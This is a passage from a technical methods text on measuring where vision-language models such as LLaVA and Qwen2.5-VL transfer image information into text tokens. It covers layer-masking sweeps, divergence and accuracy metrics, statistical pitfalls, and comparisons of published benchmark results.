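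When $D(1)$ is close to zero, the image made almost no difference to the answer, so the question can't show where visual information moved. The ratio then consists mostly of noise. Suppose one question has $D(1)=2.0$ and $D(k)=0.1$, a ratio of 5%, and another has $D(1)=0.002$ and $D(k)=0.004$, a ratio of 200%. The average of the two ratios is 102.5%, which suggests that the cut destroyed everything. Dividing the summed $D(k)$ by the summed $D(1)$ gives 5.2%. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents division by zero but doesn't make such items informative. It is better to sum first, or to exclude items below a minimum $D(1)$ fixed in advance and report how many there were. (The section on choosing the questions deals with benchmarks that a model can answer without the image.)

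Accuracy needs the same correction. *Find the Fungible* defines the relative drop as

$$\Delta(l) = \frac{A_0 - A_l}{A_0}$$

where $A_0$ is the full score and $A_l$ the score after removing all image tokens following layer $l$, and takes the first layer where the drop stays within a tolerance. (It counts layers from zero, so its $l$ corresponds to $k = l+2$ here.) This scales by the whole score, including the part that the model earns without looking. If a model scores 80 with the image and 72 without it, a tolerance of 5% allows a loss of 4 points, which is half of what the image contributed. Dividing by $A_0 - A(1)$, where $A(1)$ is the score without the image, shows this loss as 50%.

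### Uneven averages, small samples and rounding

KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few items can account for most of its average. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured it for each token of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers to visual mathematics problems, comparing predictions with and without the image. Most tokens had small values and a few had very large ones. To keep the largest values from dominating, the paper replaced each value $S$ with $\ln(1+S)$ before further processing.

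For a sweep, keeping the raw values and showing the median next to the mean is usually more informative. The median can also miss effects, though. If only 30% of the questions need the image in late layers, it can be flat throughout those layers. Plotting the share of items above a fixed divergence reveals this minority.

A confidence interval over items shows how much the curve could change with a different set of questions. The simplest way to compute one is the bootstrap, which draws the same number of items at random with replacement, recomputes the whole curve, repeats this about a thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the values at each layer. Where several questions share a picture, as in the benchmarks MME, POPE and AI2D, the bootstrap should resample pictures instead of questions, because questions about the same picture are not independent.

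Small samples are a particular problem for accuracy. Chowdhury and colleagues chose their layers with 100 validation questions per benchmark. If a mask turns three of those answers from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 2 points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 2, so the mask could be harmless or damaging. For LLaVA-v1.6-7B on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs, the layers they selected with a tolerance of 1% lowered test accuracy from 60.1% to 53.4%, a relative loss of 11%. Sampling error may not be the only cause, because they selected early and late layers in separate sweeps and then combined them. But two losses of 1% would add up to only 2%, unless each made the other worse.

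Rounding limits how small a change we can detect with a divergence. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If two answers have equal logits in that range and rounding moves one logit by a single step, the rounding alone produces a KL divergence of about 0.002 nats. Computing the final probabilities in 32-bit precision helps, but it can't undo rounding in earlier layers.

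The experimenter can measure this noise by running the masking code with $k=L+1$, where it should change nothing, and by repeating the unmasked run with a different batch size. Differences no larger than this noise don't count as an effect of the image.

### Long answers

A one-token answer requires comparing only one pair of distributions, while a caption may require comparing fifty, and each comparison depends on the words that come before that token.

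One method is to fix the answer in advance and feed it to both runs token by token (teacher forcing). At each position $t$, both runs have the same preceding words and predict the next one. The average over $T$ tokens is

$$D(k) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P_t\,\|\,Q_t^{(k)}\right)$$

The fixed text can be the unmasked model's own answer or a reference answer from the dataset. The model's own answer is safer when measuring a divergence, because a reference may contain phrases the model would never use. Wei and colleagues use reference answers, and average over the tokens in each answer before averaging over questions. This gives every question equal weight, whereas pooling all tokens would give more weight to long answers.

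*Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) scores each token of a fixed answer with Jensen-Shannon divergence, then divides each score by the total for the answer. This works for ranking the tokens within an answer, as the paper does. It would make the scores unusable for a sweep, because they would add up to 1 at every cut layer, however little the mask changed the output.

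The other method lets the masked model write freely. This is closer to real use, but a single changed token can make the rest of its text differ from the unmasked model's. If one run begins "A man in a yellow shirt" and the other "The image shows a man in a yellow shirt", almost every position differs although the content is the same. Comparing the runs token by token is meaningless after the first difference, so the experimenter has to compare the finished texts. Ghosh and colleagues use exact match for short answers and semantic similarity for captions. Similarity scores change little when a caption is reworded, but they may also change little when "yellow" becomes "blue". Kaduri and colleagues compared lists of objects, which is more specific but depends on another model to match the objects.

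A fixed answer has a weakness too, because its earlier words can reveal what the image shows. Once the text contains "a man in a yellow shirt", a masked model can predict a later "yellow" by copying. In *FG-TRACER*, Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026) gave three models the complete written reasoning for questions about charts and scored only the final answer. Blocking attention from the text to the image then had much less effect than when they scored the reasoning as well, and almost none in Llama 3.2-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL. A small effect late in a fixed answer may therefore mean that the earlier words already contain the information the model needs.

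FG-TRACER also offers a measure for long answers. It multiplies the probabilities of all $L$ answer tokens (here $L$ is the answer's length, not the number of layers), takes the $L$-th root, and reports the relative change:

$$\Delta = \frac{\hat p^{\,1/L} - p^{\,1/L}}{p^{\,1/L}} \cdot 100, \qquad p = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_i,\quad \hat p = \prod_{i=1}^{L} \hat p_i$$

where the hats mark the masked run. The authors describe the method as numerically stabilised, and the root is what makes answers of different lengths comparable. The chart answers average 125 tokens. If a mask lowers every token's probability by 5%, the probability of the whole answer falls by 99.84%, so nearly any mask would seem catastrophic. With the root, the change is −5%. Saporita and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2-Vision. Without the root, the differences between layers became hard to see for captions and written-out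 reasoning, but remained visible for short answers.

The measure is a transformed average of log-probabilities, since

$$\frac{\Delta}{100} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i}\right) - 1$$

This is the form to program because multiplying the probabilities first can produce a number too small to store. For example, the product for 300 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and taking a root afterwards can't recover the lost value.

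Averaging corrects for answer length but hides changes in single words. If "yellow" loses 90% of its probability in a 125-token answer and nothing else changes, $\Delta$ is only −1.8%, a smaller drop than if every token lost 5%. Yuan and colleagues reject perplexity, another average over tokens, for a similar reason. They found that it rises relatively little when a model gets no image, although the model then does much worse on visual tasks.

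Saporita and colleagues therefore also apply their formula to individual words. In Qwen2.5-VL's captions, blocking the text's access to the image lowered the probability of "another" by 54.5% and of "image" by 0.6%. They included only frequent words, so the figures don't cover rare object names. Before running a masking sweep, the experimenter can mark the words that name visual facts, then score those words separately.

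### Visual-token withdrawal as an early case

In 2024, Lin and colleagues used KL divergence to choose the cut layer for their method, visual tokens withdrawal (VTW). They take 20 items from the target dataset, try each cut layer from 5 upward, and stop at the first one where the divergence between normal and masked output is below 0.003. Their formula applies KL to the logits, but they must mean the probabilities computed from the logits.

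This threshold is strict. Total variation is never more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so 0.003 nats allows at most 3.9% of the probability to move. But with so few items, the result can depend on one of them. If the method averages over items, 19 with a divergence of 0.001 and one with 0.05 give a mean of 0.00345, and the layer fails. The threshold is also absolute, so it is easier to meet on a dataset where the image matters little.

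Lin and colleagues tested other thresholds with LLaVA-1.5-7B on the picture questions of ScienceQA, where the unmasked model scored 69.61%. A threshold of 0.006 selected layer 12, which gave 69.01% accuracy, and thresholds from 0.003 down to 0.001 all selected layer 15, which gave 69.70%. So the divergence was at least 0.005 at layer 12 and below 0.001 at layer 15. Between these layers, divergence fell at least fivefold while accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, a difference that a small accuracy test would have missed.

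Their best-known evidence for transfer comes from MME, a benchmark that adds up scores from 14 subtasks:

| Input to LLaVA-1.5-7B | MME score |
|---|---|
| Image in all layers | 1866.10 |
| No image | 970.89 |
| White image in layers 1–16, then removed | 845.39 |
| Real image in layers 1–16, then removed | 1872.43 |

The model gets 52% of its score without the image, so the image adds only 895 points. Keeping the image for sixteen layers was enough to recover all of them. The model scored lower with a white image than with no image, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the text had absorbed misleading information from the white image before the cut. The result supports early transfer, with two reservations. Their equation for a cut at layer 16 removes the image before that layer, but their description of this experiment keeps it through layer 16, so the cut is either $k=16$ or $k=17$. Changes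 in individual categories also partly offset each other in the total, with code reasoning falling from 67.5 to 57.5 and commonsense reasoning rising from 112.9 to 121.4.

Yuan and colleagues later confirmed the result on some benchmarks but not on others. When they applied the cut at layer 16 to the same model, its score barely changed on the multiple-choice benchmark MMBench (64.1 to 64.0), but fell on two benchmarks of open questions about photographs, GQA (61.9 to 55.1) and VQAv2 (76.5 to 66.3). These losses count against layer 16 as a general cutoff but not against the KL criterion, because Lin and colleagues had set layer 16 by hand for their main results to keep the computation below that of FastV.

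Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, looked for the "information horizon", the layer after which image tokens no longer matter. They kept a single image token at a given layer, then removed it too, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer's first token changed. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this change, averaged over image tokens, came close to zero at layer 16 on MME but only at layer 24 on TextVQA. Removing all the image tokens at those layers left the benchmark scores close to normal. The horizon also appeared when they averaged the change over every token of the correct answer, although that measure was worse at identifying which image tokens to keep.

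Wu and colleagues criticise VTW for using one fixed layer. The criticism fits VTW's main experiments, though Lin and colleagues do say that the right layer depends on the model and the task. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing image tokens even near the end of the network hurt accuracy at reading text. After an initial pruning step, removing all remaining image tokens at layer 26 of 28 gave 76.3% on TextVQA, while keeping a random quarter of the image tokens from layer 25 on gave 82.7%.

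## Running the sweep and reading the curve

Wang and colleagues published the scores from their sweeps of five models, so readers can check how much the reported location depends on the task and on what counts as "recovered".

### The procedure

1. Fix the questions, the prompt wording, the image resolution and the position numbers of the text tokens. Position numbers can matter: with the image removed at layer 16, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 85.96 on the benchmark POPE when Lin and colleagues kept the original numbers, and 85.41 when they renumbered the remaining tokens. Make the model always choose its most probable token, because random sampling would make even two identical runs differ.
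2. Run the model without a mask ($k = L+1$) and with the image masked in all layers ($k = 1$). If the two scores are close, choose other questions. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 36.44 with the image and 33.78 without it, so the image's whole benefit is 2.66 points.
3. Decide what share of the image's benefit will count as recovered, and write it down.
4. Run every cut layer from 2 to $L$.
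5. For each cut, compute the divergence from the unmasked output and the share of the benefit recovered.
6. Resample the pictures, as described in the previous section, and recompute the whole curve each time, including its two ends. This gives an interval for each point and also for the layer where the plateau starts.
7. Read off the onset, the steepest rise and the start of the plateau.

With $A(k)$ as the score at cut layer $k$, the share recovered is

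$$S(k) = \frac{A(k) - A(1)}{A(L+1) - A(1)}$$

Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, scale their scores the same way. They note that a scaled score can fall below 0, when the model does worse with partial access to the image than with none, or rise above 1, when the masked model does better than the full model.

The onset is the first cut from which the share stays clearly above zero. The plateau starts at the first cut from which the share stays at or above the threshold for all later cuts. Checking the later cuts matters because the share can fall back below the threshold after first reaching it. On POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-3B passes 99% at $k=26$, drops just below it at $k=27$, and stays above it only from $k=28$.

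For one-token answers, the experimenter can nearly halve the computation by storing the unmasked run's hidden states and starting each masked run at layer $k$. This works because the layers before $k$ compute the same thing in both runs. For a 32-layer model, it reduces the layer passes per question from 1,056 to 560.

### Layer numbering

Papers describe the same cut in several ways. In a 32-layer model, all of these mean $k = 13$:

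| Wording | Conversion to k |
|---|---|
| "Drop the last 20 layers" | 32 − 20 + 1 |
| "Keep the image in the first 12 layers" | 12 + 1 |
| "Remove the image after layer 12" | 12 + 1 |
| "Remove the image at layer 13", if layer 13 already runs without it | 13 |
| "Remove the image after layer 11", counting from zero | 11 + 2 |

Shi and colleagues report how many final layers run without the image. Dropping it from the last 16, 20 and 24 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which corresponds to cuts at $k=17$, 13 and 9, gave POPE scores of 86.0, 83.2 and 38.1, compared with 86.4 unmasked. Misreading "drop 20" as a cut at layer 20 would place the first substantial loss seven layers too late.

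Shi and colleagues' scores at $k=17$ and $k=13$ are close to those of Wang and colleagues (87.04 and 82.07), but at $k=9$ Shi and colleagues report 38.1 and Wang and colleagues report 51.50. The two papers may use different metrics. In Shi and colleagues' table, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA scores only 11.5 on POPE at $k=17$, which is hard to explain as accuracy on yes/no questions. It would make sense as an F1 score for the "yes" answers, which falls to zero if a model always answers "no".

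To check the numbering in code, count the layers whose cache still contains image entries. There should be $k-1$ of them.

### The LLaVA curve on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues ran the sweep to improve models. They suspected that training on images had damaged the language ability of the late layers, and wanted to find where they could mix the original language model's weights back in without losing visual information. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and four Qwen models.

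Two of their benchmarks show how differently the curve can behave. POPE asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. GQA asks about scenes and the relations between objects, and often requires several steps. These are some of the scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the share recovered computed from them:

| Cut layer k | POPE | Share recovered | GQA | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
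| 1 (no image) | 54.24 | 0% | 32.20 | 0% |
| 2 | 48.93 | −16% | 37.99 | 19% |
| 5 | 45.75 | −26% | 38.93 | 23% |
| 9 | 51.50 | −8% | 41.39 | 31% |
| 11 | 56.45 | 7% | 43.54 | 38% |
| 12 | 67.14 | 39% | 46.41 | 48% |
| 13 | 82.07 | 85% | 51.38 | 65% |
| 16 | 86.88 | 99.7% | 54.87 | 76% |
| 20 | 87.07 | 100% | 59.06 | 90% |
| 26 | 87.09 | 100% | 61.95 | 100% |
| 33 (no mask) | 86.98 | 100% | 61.93 | 100% |

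The image adds 32.74 points to the model's score on POPE, and the model recovers 27.83 of them (85%) at $k=13$. On GQA, the image adds 29.73 points, and the model recovers 19.18 of them (65%) at the same $k$.

Image access at layers 11 and 12 accounts for 78% of the total POPE benefit. Moving the cut from 11 to 12 gives the text access to the image at layer 11, which adds 10.7 points, and access at layer 12 adds another 14.9. From $k=16$ to the end, seventeen more layers of access add only 0.10 points.

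GQA has no such jump. The largest gain from a single layer is 5.8 points, from layer 1, followed by 5.0 from layer 12. Between $k=13$ and $k=20$, each added layer contributes 1.1 points on average, and between $k=20$ and $k=26$ about 0.5. Calling layer 12 "the fusion layer" of LLaVA would be a fair summary of the POPE curve and a poor one of the GQA curve. (The benchmarks also differ in answer format, which the next section discusses.)

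An older result is a rough check on the POPE curve. When Lin and colleagues removed the image at a random layer between 8 and 24, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 76.05 on POPE. Wang and colleagues' scores for cuts at the same layers average 77.4.

### What the plateau does and doesn't locate

The start of the plateau is the depth after which the model no longer needs the image for that task. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B needs the image only in layers 1 to 15. As in the toy model, text tokens may still attend to the image in later layers.

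The curve is even less informative about where transfer began. Suppose an answer needs two facts from the image, and the question tokens copy one at layer 3 and the other at layer 12. The score may stay at the no-image level until $k=13$, although half of the transfer happened nine layers earlier. The POPE scores themselves suggest some early effect. They fall from 54.24 at $k=1$ to 45.75 at $k=5$, so access to the image in the first four layers did change the answers, even though it made them worse. (The content of the image need not be the cause, because image tokens also affect how attention is distributed.)

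The gain from each added layer shows its effect when the text has had access to the image at all earlier layers and will have none later, so it doesn't measure how much the layer contributes in normal operation. For example, access at layer 1 recovers 19% of the benefit on GQA, but the full model might do almost as well without it, because later layers could supply the same information.

Palacios and colleagues tested this in reverse, removing the image from the first layers and leaving it in the later ones. In those first layers, they blocked the text's access to the image and passed the image tokens through unprocessed. They averaged results over six benchmarks, including GQA, with 2,000 questions from each. LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B all kept more than 90% of their performance, on the scale above, without the image in the first six layers. Performance fell to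 chance only when the image was missing from about the first half of the network.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two sweeps together show that layers 1 to 6 mostly don't need the image if later layers have it, and that layers from 16 on don't need it for POPE if earlier layers have it. Layers 7 to 15 are therefore the best candidates for the transfer that POPE needs, while for GQA the range extends well beyond layer 15. This is an inference from separate experiments, since neither group masked both ends at once on the same questions. It also seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' finding that blocking the question's access to the image in the first five layers of the same model did the most damage.

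### How the threshold moves the location

"Recovered" could reasonably mean 90%, 95% or 99% of the image's benefit. Applying each threshold to Wang and colleagues' tables gives these starting points for the plateau:

| Model | Layers | POPE, k at 90 / 95 / 99% | GQA, k at 90 / 95 / 99% | Depth with image access at 95%, POPE and GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 14 / 16 / 16 | 20 / 22 / 26 | 47% and 66% |
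| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36 | 22 / 23 / 28 | 33 / 33 / 35 | 61% and 89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 18 / 19 / 21 | 24 / 25 / 28 | 64% and 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36 | 18 / 20 / 21 | 26 / 31 / 35 | 53% and 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 19 / 20 / 20 | 26 / 31 / 35 | 53% and 83% |

The last column is $(k-1)/L$, the share of the layers that still have access to the image.

The choice of threshold matters little when the curve is steep but a lot when it is gradual. For LLaVA on POPE, switching between the three thresholds moves the start of the plateau by at most two layers. For both Qwen3-VL models on GQA, the plateau starts at layer 26 or layer 35, depending on the threshold. Someone who chose the threshold after seeing the curve could therefore support either "the image is dispensable in the last quarter of the network" or "the image is necessary almost to the end". Fixing the threshold beforehand prevents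 this. Publishing the whole curve, as Wang and colleagues did, lets readers apply their own threshold.

A stricter threshold can require more precision than the data provide. POPE has 9,000 questions, so for LLaVA the last 1% of the benefit corresponds to about 29 answers. If a mask changes 90 answers at random, some for better and some for worse, the net change has a 95% interval of about ±19 answers. Even at the 90% threshold, one question can change the result. Qwen3-VL-8B recovers 89.99% of the benefit at $k=18$, less than one question short, so its starting layer is given as 19. Reporting an interval for the starting layer would show this uncertainty.

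Choosing the cut with a threshold is more reliable than taking the one with the highest score, because differences between scores on a plateau are mostly noise. LLaVA's best POPE score is 87.10, first reached at $k=24$ and repeated at $k=25$. Its score at $k=16$, eight layers before it first reaches that best score, is only 0.22 points lower.

Wu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B was most accurate on POPE, ScienceQA and MME when they removed all image tokens at layer 20. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best layer was about 15. In their equations, removal happens after the named layer, so these layers correspond to $k=21$ and about $k=16$. Both match the 99% starting points for POPE in the table, so the two groups' results agree well despite their different criteria.

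### Comparing models

In all four Qwen models, the plateau starts later than in LLaVA, on both benchmarks and at every threshold. The order among the Qwen models depends on whether the start is measured in layers or as a percentage of the model's depth. On POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reaches 95% one layer earlier than Qwen3-VL-8B, but it has eight fewer layers, so it needs the image for 64% of its depth, compared with 53% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A comparison between models of different depths should give both figures.

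The GQA curves of the Qwen models also contain false plateaus, where the score flattens before reaching its unmasked level. From $k=23$ to $k=28$, Qwen2.5-VL-3B stays between 49.7 and 50.1, with only about 70% of the benefit recovered, and then climbs to 60.00. Both Qwen3-VL models flatten in the same way between $k=20$ and $k=24$, with roughly two thirds recovered. A sweep should therefore continue past any flat stretch that is below the unmasked score.

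Averages can hide other irregularities. POPE has three subsets, which differ in how the absent objects were chosen. When the cut for Qwen3-VL-8B moves from 21 to 22, its score on the adversarial subset falls from 89.83 to 87.13 and its score on the random subset rises from 89.87 to 90.67, but the average changes by only half a point. Opposite shifts like these in the middle of a plateau could come from a change in the evaluation settings or a mix-up in the table, so it makes sense to rerun both cuts before attributing the shifts to layer 21.

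### Three stages, and the explanation for them

Wang and colleagues divide the curve into three stages at the points where performance changes abruptly. In the early stage, they write, the model processes image and text largely separately, with only shallow interaction. In the middle stage, it aligns the two in a shared semantic space, and scores rise quickly. In the late stage, the text representations already contain the visual information, so further access to the image helps little, and continued fusion weakens the model's language ability.

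The curve starts low, rises and then flattens, although on GQA the boundaries between these parts are hard to place. The explanations for this shape go beyond what the curve shows, and the evidence for them varies.

Low scores at early cuts could mean that the model is processing the image separately from the text, or that transfer to the text has started but isn't yet sufficient. Palacios and colleagues found some evidence of separate processing in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. Between about layers 6 and 12, blocking the text's access to the image did no harm, but skipping the processing of the image tokens as well did a lot of harm. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they found that image processing and transfer to the text took place at the same depths. An early stage of separate processing may therefore exist in only some models.

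A rising score doesn't show that image and text share a semantic space, because masking doesn't compare their representations. Palacios and colleagues compared them by replacing images with captions and checking whether the same prompts remained neighbours. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the match was strongest from layer 6 to layer 13, which overlaps with the steep part of the POPE curve. This makes it plausible that alignment causes the rise, but the overlap doesn't establish it.

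The curve gives the least support to the claim about declining language ability. If access to the image in the late layers did harm, masking it there should raise the score, but LLaVA's best masked POPE score is only 0.12 points above the unmasked one. The main evidence comes from the merging experiment, where mixing the original language model's attention weights into the late layers raised LLaVA's scores from 86.98 to 87.59 on POPE and from 61.93 to 62.24 on GQA. Doing the same in the early layers, the middle layers or all layers lowered both scores.

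These gains are small, and Wang and colleagues report the best setting they found for each model and benchmark, which favours their method. The mixing coefficients also don't have to add up to 1. For LLaVA on POPE, Wang and colleagues added 0.1 times the original weights to 1.3 times the fine-tuned ones, so part of the gain could come from scaling up the attention weights rather than from restoring language ability. Late merging may do better than early merging only because the late layers are less sensitive to changes.

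The merged models also paid more attention to the image in the late layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of the question tokens' attention that went to the image rose from about 0.1 to 0.3. If this increase contributed to the gains, then access to the image in the late layers can help a modified model even where the original model didn't need it. A plateau describes the model as trained and doesn't show that its late layers can't use the image.

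Wang and colleagues find the bend in the curve, then search nearby for the starting layer for merging that gives the best merged model on each benchmark. The layer they choose therefore does not measure the plateau either. For Qwen3-VL-8B on GQA, it was layer 18, where a cut recovers only 56% of the image's benefit.

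## Choosing the questions and the length of the answer

A sweep locates the end of transfer for one model on one kind of question, and in the same model transfer can end many layers earlier or later for other questions. For example, Shi and colleagues tested models on nine benchmarks while removing the image from more and more of the final layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing it from the last 8 of 28 layers barely changed the POPE score, from 86.1 to 86.2, but cut TextVQA from 82.8 to 15.3.

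### Choosing an option or writing out a string

These are the scores for seven of the nine benchmarks, with the cuts converted to $k$:

| Benchmark | Form of the answer | No mask | k = 25 | k = 21 | k = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | option | 87.2 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 87.2 |
| POPE | yes or no | 86.1 | 86.3 | 86.2 | 79.5 |
| SEED-Bench | option | 77.6 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| CV-Bench | option | 80.8 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 69.1 |
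| TextVQA | written | 82.8 | 74.1 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| OCRBench | written | 82.2 | 76.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| ChartQA | written | 83.2 | 82.7 | 20.5 | 17.4 |

At $k=21$, scores are intact on the benchmarks with a fixed set of answers but have collapsed on those with written answers. Shi and colleagues conclude that a few late layers handle reading text, and their swapping experiment also suggests this. But the three benchmarks with written answers are also the three that depend on reading text, so the table can't separate the effect of having to read text from the effect of having to write an answer.

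A score from Wang and colleagues helps to distinguish between them. SEED-Bench-2-Plus has 2,300 multiple-choice questions about charts, maps and web pages, so its images are full of text too. At the same cut, the same model scored 70.36, compared with 70.27 unmasked and 44.58 without the image. The model had therefore taken in the visual information these questions require by layer 20.

Choosing an option plausibly requires much less information from the image than writing a string. Picking one of four options takes at most two bits, and the prompt already contains their wording. If a sign reads "Bakery" and the other options are "Pharmacy", "Bank" and "Library", partial information about the word, or about the bread in the window, may be enough. Without the options, the model has to pick each token of the word from a vocabulary of about 150,000, which can take up to about 17 bits.

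The form of the answer is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. GQA also has open questions, about ordinary photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 52.51 on it at $k=21$, compared with 60.35 unmasked and 34.52 without the image, so it kept 70% of the image's benefit. None of the other eight benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' sweep lost more than 0.11 points at this cut. So an open answer seems to cost something even when there is no text to read, but far less than on TextVQA. GQA answers are mostly common words like "left" or "table", while a name on a sign may take several tokens and be impossible to guess from the scene. (GQA also includes yes/no questions. Scoring those separately would show whether the loss falls on the open ones.)

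Several other differences could contribute:

- Many questions about charts and maps don't depend on exact spelling.
- A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, while a written answer with one wrong letter may earn nothing.
- The two groups may have used different prompts or image resolutions. Their code seems to agree on the cut itself, because POPE and MMMU stay within about 0.1 points of their unmasked scores in both papers.

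Shi and colleagues define their mask as part of decoding, but it very probably acts during prefill as well. A mask that started only at decoding would damage longer answers and leave one-token answers intact, which could explain the pattern in the table. But it would leave one-token answers intact at every cut, and the POPE score falls to 79.5 at $k=17$.

A direct test would be to ask the TextVQA questions twice, once as open-ended questions and once with four options, the wrong ones differing from the right one by a letter or two. If the model still chose correctly at $k=21$, the spelling had already reached the text positions, and the late layers need the image only to write it out. If it failed, the spelling probably hadn't reached those positions.

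### Different answers about the same pictures

Ghosh and colleagues used the same images throughout and varied the form of the answer. They took the images from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, and tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For each cut layer, they deleted the image tokens after that layer. In the first condition, the model gave a single token that named an option. In the second, it gave the option's index and the answer text, and both had to match exactly. In the third, it wrote a caption, which they scored by its similarity in meaning to a reference caption.

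All three kinds of answer got worse as the cut moved earlier. Single-token accuracy declined smoothly, while exact match for index plus answer fell much further. Caption similarity dropped sharply when the cut came in the shallow layers, and captions approached the full model's quality only when the image stayed available until late in the network. LLaVA recovered the most as later layers regained access to the image, and InternVL the least.

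This design rules out the pictures as the cause, but the three measures aren't equally strict. If a cut leaves each token with a 95% chance of being right, a ten-token answer that must match exactly is right only about 60% of the time. It therefore looks more dependent on the image than a one-token answer, even though each token lost the same amount of accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that the depth where performance stabilises depends on how strict the evaluation is as well as how complex the output is.

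The index in the index-plus-answer condition suggests that the options appear in the prompt. If so, a model that has chosen an option only needs to copy its wording, and the extra losses might come from copying or formatting errors that are a side effect of the mask.

The comparison would be fairer if every condition used the same measure, such as the average change in log-probability per token, scaled against a run without the image. The experimenter could then check each token to see whether the tenth word of an answer depends on the image in later layers than the first word does.

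Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning compensates for an early cut. On M3CoT, a dataset of multi-step visual questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B either answered in one token or first wrote a summary, a caption and a chain of reasoning. With early cuts, the single-token answers were more often correct. The caption deteriorated the most, the reasoning less, and the summary least. The final answer sometimes stayed correct even when the text before it had got worse, so a sweep that scores only the final answer can miss damage to the explanation.

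When Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned the cut models to imitate the full model's outputs, captions recovered well at most cut depths, and almost completely when the cut came late. Answers to ChartQA questions without options recovered much less. This suggests that captioning depends on late image access partly because of how the model was trained, and that further training can reduce this dependence, though less so for reading exact values from charts. The recovery doesn't show that the image information was already in the text before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning may have moved the transfer to earlier layers.

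### Why a long answer may return to the image

Ghosh and colleagues argue that a model conditions on the image at every decoding step of a long answer, while a one-token answer requires only one visual decision. That explains why the model uses the image more often for long answers, but not why it needs the image in later layers. Under a cut at layer $k$, every generated token can still read the image in layers 1 to $k-1$.

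A likely reason is that a generated token needs several layers to form a specific query. It enters layer 1 as the embedding of a single word. Suppose the caption so far is "a man in a yellow shirt holding". The last position must take in "man" from the earlier text before its query can pick out the region around his hands. If the cut comes before that layer, the specific query forms too late. This is an inference from how attention works, and neither paper tests it directly.

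For a short question such as "What colour is the shirt?", the question tokens can collect the relevant visual information during prefill, and the answer position can read it from them. "Describe the image" doesn't specify what to collect, so its few tokens would have to store everything that the caption might mention. They seem to store a fair amount. In the experiment by Kaduri and colleagues described earlier, descriptions still matched about half as well as usual when the generated tokens had no access to the image. The rest of the usual performance depended on the generated tokens having that access.

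Reading a long string from a picture poses the same problem more strictly, because where the model has to look depends on what it has just written. After writing "Saint", for example, it has to find the next word on the sign. This could explain why the model needs image tokens until later layers for TextVQA and OCRBench than for captioning, though the rarity of the strings may also be the reason.

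### What the model can answer without looking

If the model can use its language prior alone to answer most of the questions it gets right, the image adds little to the score and the curve is nearly flat, whatever happens inside the network.

The image raises LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MMMU by 2.66 points, or 24 more correct answers on the 900-question validation set. If masking removed half of that gain, the model would lose 12 correct answers, or 1.3 points. On POPE, losing half of the gain would lower the score by 16.4 points.

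Even the difference of 24 answers could be noise. If hiding the image switches 150 answers between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely, the net change has a 95% range of about ±24. LLaVA's MMMU scores stay between 32.00 and 36.78 over the whole sweep, so that curve doesn't reliably show where the model integrates visual information.

The same caution applies to gains. Shi and colleagues report that every model in their table scored highest on MMMU with the image missing from some layers, by up to 1.8 points, and they take this as a sign that those layers are redundant for the task. If they used the same 900 questions, a gain of 1.8 points is about 16 more correct answers, and it comes from the best of several cuts.

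How much a benchmark depends on the image also varies by model. These differences come from Wang and colleagues' scores:

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B: without, with image | Added by image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: without, with image | Added by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 33.78, 36.44 | 2.66 | 39.33, 50.89 | 11.56 |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 35.35, 41.06 | 5.71 | 44.58, 70.27 | 25.69 |
| MMStar | 23.45, 33.77 | 10.32 | 26.82, 62.65 | 35.83 |
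| RealWorldQA | 35.82, 56.08 | 20.26 | 44.18, 69.54 | 25.36 |
| POPE | 54.24, 86.98 | 32.74 | 50.00, 87.51 | 37.51 |

MMMU is a poor choice for LLaVA but may be usable for Qwen. LLaVA gains little from the images in MMMU and SEED-Bench-2-Plus, perhaps because it can't resolve their details. The small gain isn't evidence of a strong prior, since Qwen scores higher than LLaVA without the image on both benchmarks. The comparison between SEED-Bench-2-Plus and TextVQA therefore works for Qwen but would be weak for LLaVA, because the image adds less than six points to LLaVA's multiple-choice score.

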